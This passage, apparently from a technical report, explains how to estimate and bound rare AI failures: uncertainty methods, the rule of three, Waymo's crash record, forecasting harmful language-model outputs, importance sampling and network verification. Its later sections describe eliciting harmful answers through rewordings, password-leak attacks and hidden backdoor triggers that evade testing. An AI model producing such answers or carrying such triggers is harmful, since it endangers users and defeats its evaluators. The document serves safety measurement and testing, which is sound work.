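confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is zero on the boundary between the classes and grows with distance from it. Suppose it grows by 1 per unit of distance and all the training cases lie within 3 units. A case at distance 2 gets a confidence of 88%, and a case at distance 10, far beyond the training data, gets 99.995%. The formula contains no term for how many training examples are nearby. Large networks are more complicated, but their last step is usually a version of this formula with more classes.

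The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the listed answers. A triage model whose only possible answers are "healthy", "flu" and "sepsis" will divide 100% among those three even when the patient has been poisoned. Adding "poisoning" helps with that case but not with conditions still missing from the list, and the National Academies point out that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will arise in a system's environment.

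### Ensembles, Bayesian methods and credal sets

An ensemble is a group of models, often ten or so copies of one network with different random starts. Because underspecification makes such copies diverge on unfamiliar cases, their disagreement can serve as a warning. The usual calculation uses entropy, H, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50–50 one:

H(average prediction) = average H of the members + disagreement

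If all ten members of an ensemble predict a 50% chance of sepsis for a patient, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, so the total is still 1 bit, but disagreement accounts for 0.53 of it. Researchers interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the rest as aleatoric.

Ensemble members trained on the same data can all be wrongly confident about the same inputs. Löhr and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and checked whether their uncertainty rose for images of other kinds. A conventional ensemble was more uncertain about a breast image than about a blood cell in only 4% of random pairs. With everyday photographs, similar ensembles were more uncertain about the image of another kind in over 90% of pairs. Löhr and colleagues cite an argument by Li and colleagues (2025)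 that may explain the failure, which is that ensembles measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the models that explain the training data well. The final prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions, and their spread represents epistemic uncertainty. For large networks, developers can only approximate this weighting, and where training data are missing, the result depends mostly on the prior. Some researchers therefore repeat the calculation with several priors and keep all the results.

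The result is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. Suppose a car has crossed a stretch of road k times without a crash. The best single estimate of the crash probability is 0, even if k is 1. Löhr and colleagues instead keep every probability p that makes the clean record at least 0.15 times as likely as the best estimate does. The chance of k clean crossings is (1 − p)^k, so the set runs from 0 up to

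1 − 0.15^(1/k)

which is 0.85 after one crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

In their simulated driving task, a short route has a 27% chance of a crash but a higher average reward than a safe detour (20.4 against 14). A planner that minimised CVaR using the single best estimates took the short route as long as its data contained no crash. When it used credal sets instead, it always took the detour and never crashed. This reduced the average reward by nearly a third, even when the data were sufficient to establish the crash rate, because CVaR also penalises known risks. The planner rated the detour as safe only because the data included 1,000 crash-free crossings of each part of it. With little data on any route, it would have rated them all as dangerous.

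Unlike stretches of road, patients do not repeat exactly, so for classification Löhr and colleagues count similar training cases, measuring similarity in the network's internal representation. When there are fewer similar cases, the credal set is wider. They tried this on simulated triage in which sending a septic patient home costs 20 and the training data contain about six patients with atypical sepsis. Compared with a standard model, their method reduced the CVaR of the costs from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. When they applied the same cautious rule to an ensemble's credal sets, it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at roughly three times the mean cost. With 30 atypical cases instead of six, the two kinds of credal set did about equally well.

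These are simulations by the method's inventors, who acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the internal representation and has no formal guarantee yet. It therefore has the same weakness as clustering, because the set will stay narrow if the representation omits whatever makes a new scanner's images different. A credal set over "healthy", "flu" and "sepsis" also leaves out poisoning, no matter how wide the set is.

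### Can ignorance be separated from chance?

Löhr and colleagues treat the two kinds of uncertainty as separate and give each its own setting, one for caution about known chances and one for caution about ignorance. Classical linear regression shows the separation at its best. If a developer fits a straight line to n points, the variance of the error in predicting a new case at x is

σ² + σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)²/S]

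where σ² is the variance of the noise, x̄ is the average input and S is the sum of the squared distances of the training inputs from x̄. The first term is aleatoric, and no amount of data reduces it. The second is epistemic, and it shrinks as data accumulate and grows as x moves away from them.

All of this assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. If it is a curve, the poor fit inflates the estimate of σ², so ignorance about the shape is counted as noise. Far from the data, where the curve and the line diverge, neither term includes the resulting error.

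The boundary between chance and missing knowledge also depends on what the developer chooses to measure. In the triage simulation, a quarter of the septic patients have features close to those of healthy people. If a model uses only those features, whether a patient with such features has sepsis is a matter of chance, and more records of the same kind will not change that. If the developer adds an informative blood test, much of what had counted as chance becomes knowledge the model was missing.

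Even with a fixed model and fixed inputs, researchers disagree about how to measure the epistemic part of the uncertainty. One measure subtracts the lowest entropy in the credal set from the highest. It gives 0.41 bits when the probability of sepsis is between 10% and 30%, but only 0.03 bits when it is between 40% and 60%, an interval of the same width. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker criticised this behaviour in 2022. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the 2026 credal paper, which uses the measure but repeats its tests with the width of the intervals instead. The paper's method outperforms the alternatives under both measures.

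The separation therefore depends on the model and the set of inputs, so it is not purely a fact about the world, but it is still useful. It may matter little for a single patient, since a doctor should probably look at a 50–50 case whatever the reason for the doubt. It matters more to a developer, because the reason determines what to do next. If there are too few examples, the developer should collect more, but if the inputs cannot distinguish the conditions, the money should go on a different test.

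A hospital deciding whether to deploy a model also needs the distinction, because uncertainty about a failure rate has the same effect as a shared fault. Suppose the best estimate is that the model will fail on 10% of 1,000 patients. If that rate is well established and the failures are independent, the hospital can expect about 80 to 120 failures. If the 10% is instead the average of two equally plausible rates, 0% and 20%, the hospital will see either no failures or about 200.

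## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be measured?

A hospital needs only a small test to tell whether a model fails on 0% or 20% of its patients. If the rate is 20%, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so testing 20 patients without a failure nearly rules that rate out. System Q's severe failures are much harder to measure. At one failure per million cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of showing none, and a system that never fails would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, a developer has to test far more cases or get more information from each one.

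### What a clean record establishes

Let p be the probability that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is improbable when p is large, so we can reject every p that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

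p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Löhr and colleagues did nearly the same calculation for their crash-free roads, with 15% in place of 5%.

The 95% describes the test procedure, in that a system whose true failure rate is 3/n or higher will pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's rate is below 3/n is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost the same limit.

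A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. If the developer repairs the fault, the system is a different one, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

After 10,000 cases without a severe failure, System Q's rate of severe failures could still be as high as 300 per million. At a loss of 4,000 each, those failures could add 1.2 to an expected risk that the developer puts at 0.009. To prefer Q to P on expected risk, the hospital needs to know that Q's rate of severe failures is below 1.25 per million, which takes 2.4 million cases without one. But even if Q's true rate is 1 per million, as claimed, it has only a 9% chance of passing that test. Zero-failure tests suit systems that are much safer than the limit they have to meet. A test that tolerates some failures would need over 100 million cases to have an 80% chance of showing that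 Q's rate is below 1.25 per million, and Q handles only a million cases a year.

Safety-critical software has the same problem in a more extreme form. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

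Redundancy would make very low failure rates testable if different versions of a program failed independently. Each of two versions would have to fail less than about once in 32,000 hours for both to fail together less than once in a billion hours, and 11 years of testing per version would show that. But Knight and Leveson had already found that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli added that experiments could not confirm independence at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

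Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, looked at what a clean record implies about the future. Someone who starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s clean hours at

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also pass without one is one half. For a chatbot that has passed 10,000 test questions, the chance of answering the next million without a failure is about 1%. Engineers can justify more confidence if they have other reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a simple design that they have checked by mathematical proof. Most of their confidence then comes from the design and the proof rather than the test.

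All these figures also assume that the tests are independent. If 10,000 test cases are 100 small variations on each of 100 situations, and the system gets either all the variations of a situation right or all of them wrong, the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

### The driverless mileage record

Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to driving in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

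Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost exactly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American urban areas. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes that injured anyone per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If we treat the human figure as exact, a count of 3 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the advantage is large even at 15%.

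In the city-level results, Waymo had no serious crashes in three of the five areas, but a count of zero depends heavily on the distance driven.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
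| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in all three cities. In Los Angeles, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, the limit is above the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record there.

Researchers have published parts of this record in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the second comparison also found 85% fewer suspected serious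 injuries. The 271.3-million-mile figures use the same methods but come from Waymo's website rather than a journal.

Much depends on how researchers estimate the human rate. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, did its own comparison on about 50 million miles and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all crashes serious enough that drivers would normally report them, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample.

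Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars people drive explains little of the gap between Waymo's safety record and that of human drivers. Some critics, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the human fleet includes old cars. But in a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in the newest cars.

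The evidence on injuries is strong and comes from more than one kind of record, but there are still too few miles to judge deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. The human rate is also a national average that includes freeways, so it is only a rough standard for city streets. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

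Adding up the miles also assumes that the same system drove all of them, but Waymo keeps releasing new software. About 50 million of the miles date from the latest three months. If a new release had changed the driving so much that only those miles were relevant, a record of no deaths could not rule out a rate as high as 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Most updates probably change the driving far less than that, but the mileage alone cannot confirm this.

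The record also doesn't extend to other roads, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone. The state's regulator said that similar incidents had happened before. Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips in every city that had them.

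Minor events happen more often than severe ones, so they can be used to estimate the rate of severe ones if the ratio between the two is known for the system being tested. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles, which was enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in low-severity collisions. Among the human drivers in Waymo's comparison, about 1 injury crash in 18 was serious. Applied to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, that ratio predicts about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The ratio failed because Waymo's mix of crashes was different, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. It overestimated serious crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a system that avoided nearly all minor collisions and occasionally failed to see a lorry.

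### Forecasting from near-failures

For language models, a better measure of near-failure is how likely a question is to get a harmful answer. A model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability shows how close the model came to failing, even when a test that asks each question once records no failure.

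Their method forecasts how high the elicitation probability of the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. They first measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

ln S = aψ + b

Here S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, so the highest of 1,000 test scores has an S of about 1/1,000. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. In a deployment with n queries, the worst one should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

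ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies using a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. Asking each query once would almost certainly produce no failure. A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the size of the exponent by the same proportion, here a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast probability for the worst of 10,000 queries is then 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60.

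In the main experiments, the researchers asked two Claude models, and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured 100 to 1,000 queries at a time and used the results to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst 72% of the time. As a baseline, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so the ordinary queries determined the shape of the tail. The baseline underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for the fit to the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may persuade a developer to release a model that needs more work.

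The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the ones outside a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can tilt it a good deal.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate this exactly without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this understates the risk. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the forecasts against real data.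 Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far on the logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that distance.

The worst query is not the only source of danger. If a deployment asks n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one elicits the failure is 63%, the same as System Q's chance of a severe failure within a year. A developer who looks only for bad queries will not find one, since no query is worse than any other. In Jones and colleagues' data, too, the overall risk could be high even though no single query was likely to produce the harmful text.

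### Sampling from a less safe model

A developer needs elicitation probabilities to use either the forecast or the formula above, and small ones take many samples to measure directly. If a model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. They first used greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next word and so gives one fixed answer, and then drew 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question.

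| Model | Questions answered harmfully in one greedy sample | Questions answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. With few samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per question it gave harmful answers to more. A buyer who compared the two on a quick test would have picked the model that does worse under heavy use.

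One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a question towards the 74.0%, so the figure does not mean that the model usually answers harmfully. The figure is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, another language model that classified the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, and its errors were spread evenly across the questions, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of them. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, the low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that they could account for at most 17.9 of the 74.0 percentage points. But a judge may well make more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, and that a capable enough model might produce harmful answers that the judge does not recognise.

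To avoid drawing 10,000 samples for every question, they use importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. The developer draws answers from a substitute model that produces harmful ones much more often, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the substitute gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

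(1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

The developer weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the substitute. Suppose the substitute answers harmfully half the time, the original does so once in 10,000 times, and the substitute is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give any particular harmful answer. In 500 samples from the substitute, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. This matches the original model's true rate, whereas 500 samples from the original would probably have contained no harmful answers.

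The estimate is correct on average if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the substitute produces some type of harmful answer much less often than the original does, most runs will contain no example of that type, and the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues choose the substitute from a family of less safe versions of the original, picking the one whose harmful answers best match the original's.

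Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, that comparison relied on 10,000 direct samples, which contain little information about probabilities below 1 in 10,000. For one question, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling. The method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems. Developers who use it must deliberately produce many failures, and in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider this potentially dangerous in itself when the failures are severe. That is a greater concern for a system that takes actions than for one whose text only a judge will read.

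An accurate estimate for one question may be a poor guide to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

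They therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer for many questions and used the results to predict the highest probability among questions they had set aside. If F(τ) is the fraction of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that the highest of n new questions exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close, but the researchers had split the reworded questions at random, so different wordings of the same question would have ended up on both sides of the split. New users will also ask questions that don't closely resemble any in the test.

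### Kinds of failure missing from the test

Extrapolation works best if the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied Jones and colleagues' forecast to real user prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

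They separate the forecast error into parts. One is noise from having only a few top scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high and may explain why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates. Another is curvature, which arises when the tail is not a straight line on the chosen scale. A third arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, which always makes the forecast lower. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line fitted to the test prompts described only the ordinary attacks.

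If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, fitting the line better won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment, use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and measure the error. They then adjust the model to reduce that error and repeat the process with new splits.

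A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When the researchers trained on the forecast error without a safeguard and with one fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses a score's contribution to the training only if that contribution would lower the score. With this restriction, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model simply to leak less, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both.

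In their other main experiment, a program had to find its way across a grid with occasional traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. When the researchers corrected both methods' forecasts, the new method did better, with a factor of 52 against 26. On the real toxic prompts, early attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left a small model almost unchanged, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

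The training sets in both main experiments included the rare kind of input, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on new examples of kinds already in those sets. A developer who does the same must already know about the dangerous kind and have examples of it. The method may spare the developer from repeating a huge test for every new use, but it does not protect against a kind of attack nobody has thought of. The largest models they trained, at 8 billion parameters, were far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

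Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also starts from inputs unlike the training data, but asks how much a given amount of use exposes the operator to them. He proposes judging the risk from such inputs by the expected maximum over a limited number of cases instead of the average. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on n cases, that quantity is

E[max(L₁, …, Lₙ)]

Suppose a scanner model makes errors on 1% of familiar images, each with a loss of 1. One image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the model always gets it wrong, with a loss of 50. The expected risk is about 0.015 per image, however many images the model reads. The expected maximum loss is about 1.1 for a clinic that reads 100 images, because probably none of them will be unfamiliar, but about 50 for a hospital network that reads 100,000. A filter that detects unfamiliar images would therefore do little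 for the clinic but greatly reduce the network's expected maximum loss. Vasiliuk's analysis of common image-recognition benchmarks found that errors on familiar inputs often make up most of the risk, in which case a developer should reduce those first. Using the expected maximum also requires knowing the rate of unfamiliar inputs and the loss they cause, which can't be estimated from a test set that contains none.

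Even a δ of one in a million between test and deployment could double System Q's rate of severe failures, and no ordinary comparison of the two sets of cases would detect it. People who want to misuse a model will also create such a difference on purpose, by changing their questions until one works. Jones and colleagues did not study differences of this kind. In the password experiment, taking the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to about 14.

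The extreme case is a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes an otherwise safe model behave unsafely. Somebody may have planted it during training, or the model may have picked it up by accident. If one prompt in 100 million contains the phrase, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment of ten billion prompts will include it about a hundred times. The rule of three remains correct, because a million clean tests support only a limit of 3 failures per million, which allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. The forecasts, however, can be wrong, because every test score can be low and the fitted line straight even if the triggered prompts produce a harmful answer every time. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt containing the phrase, but only if somebody thinks to include that prompt.

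## Can the worst case be found or bounded?

A model with a hidden trigger may have a harmless worst case over prompts without the phrase and a disastrous one over all possible prompts. For a set S of cases, the worst case is

W(S) = the largest L(h(x), y) for any case (x, y) in S

This formula contains no probabilities, so a rare case counts as much as a common one. Adding cases to S can raise W(S) but never lower it, so a buyer learns very little from a reported worst case unless the developer also states S.

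Search can give a lower limit on W(S), and proof can give an upper limit. If a tester finds a case in S with a loss of 50, W(S) is at least 50, and if someone proves that no case in S has a loss above 80, W(S) is at most 80. A search that finds no high-loss case doesn't set an upper limit, because a better search might find one. Failing to prove a limit doesn't show that the model is unsafe, because a better method might prove it.

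### Searching for failures

The simplest search is random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared it with a directed search on two kinds of simulated agent (programs that take many actions in a row). One had to drive a car without hitting a wall, and the other had to keep a humanoid body from falling. The tester could choose the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial posture, but not the chance events that followed.

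A fully trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for learning what causes its failures. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often. Their search draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

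The search needed 5 episodes to find a failure in the median driving agent, while random testing needed 1,000. For the median humanoid agent, the search needed 33 and random testing needed 110,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing that humanoid agent fail even once, which is more than its whole training took. The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had not failed, so random testing could not rank them.

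The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, so it can miss unrelated ones. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often beat random testing on the humanoid. But it found no failures for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed on others.

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system, also controls what happens after the start. At each step of a simulation, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors or the other pilot's manoeuvres. It uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If d₁ to d_T are the disturbances, it maximises

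log p(d₁) + … + log p(d_T)

among the sequences that end in a collision. A sequence of ten disturbances that each have a 1 in 10 chance has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so the search would prefer a sequence with one 1 in 10,000 disturbance and nothing else unusual. Without the probabilities, it might only discover that a pilot who deliberately steers into another aircraft can hit it. Any failure it finds is a failure in the simulator, and engineers still have to check that the real system would behave the same way.

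### Proving a limit

For image classifiers, researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no small change to an input can change the answer. Suppose the model gives class j the score f_j(x) and correctly puts input x in class c. The model is robust at x within a radius ε if

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here S is a box around one input and contains infinitely many others, so we can't test them all. A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) can instead calculate with whole ranges of values.

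For example, a tiny network might have inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its output m = a − b is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class, so the answer is right whenever m is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, m is 1.

With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a is between 1.3 and 1.7 and b is between 0.3 and 0.7. So m is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the answer is right everywhere in the box.

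With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a ≥ 0.9 and b ≤ 1.1, so it shows only that m ≥ −0.2, which doesn't rule out a negative m. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 1.3. If the box is split at x₁ = 1, m is at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the lower half and at least 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 in the upper half, so m is positive throughout the box. A search of the box would find that m can fall to 0.4, when x₂ = 0.2. The true minimum is therefore between 0.1 and 0.4, and more splitting would narrow that range.

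The difficulty is that splitting every piece in two for thirty rounds would produce about a billion pieces. Good verifiers split only where necessary, and they tighten each bound by tracking how the units depend on the same inputs.

Randomised smoothing avoids this calculation by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the most common answer. Moving the input a little shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. If the most common answer has a probability p above one half under the noise, no change to the input shorter than

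R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Length here is ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies.

If σ is 0.5 and all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the rule of three puts p at 0.9997 or higher with 95% confidence, which gives an R of about 1.7. That is a small change for a typical photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If all the values changed equally, each could move by about 0.004, or roughly one of 255 brightness steps. To double R at the same σ, the developer would need nearly a trillion copies. The method works on networks of any size because it only has to run them, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that the method requires retraining the classifier under noise.

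### What verifiers can certify

Verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

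| α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification has made progress, since the National Academies still listed VGGNet16 among the open challenges in 2025. But the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, only a single pixel changed, while transformers, a type of network that most language models use, contain more complicated operations. The proposers of the transformer problems had also removed those that a basic method could easily prove, which made the remaining ones harder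 than average.

Training a network to be provable also lowers its accuracy. On small photographs with ε = 2/255, one network trained this way classified 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% as both correct and robust. With ε = 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%.

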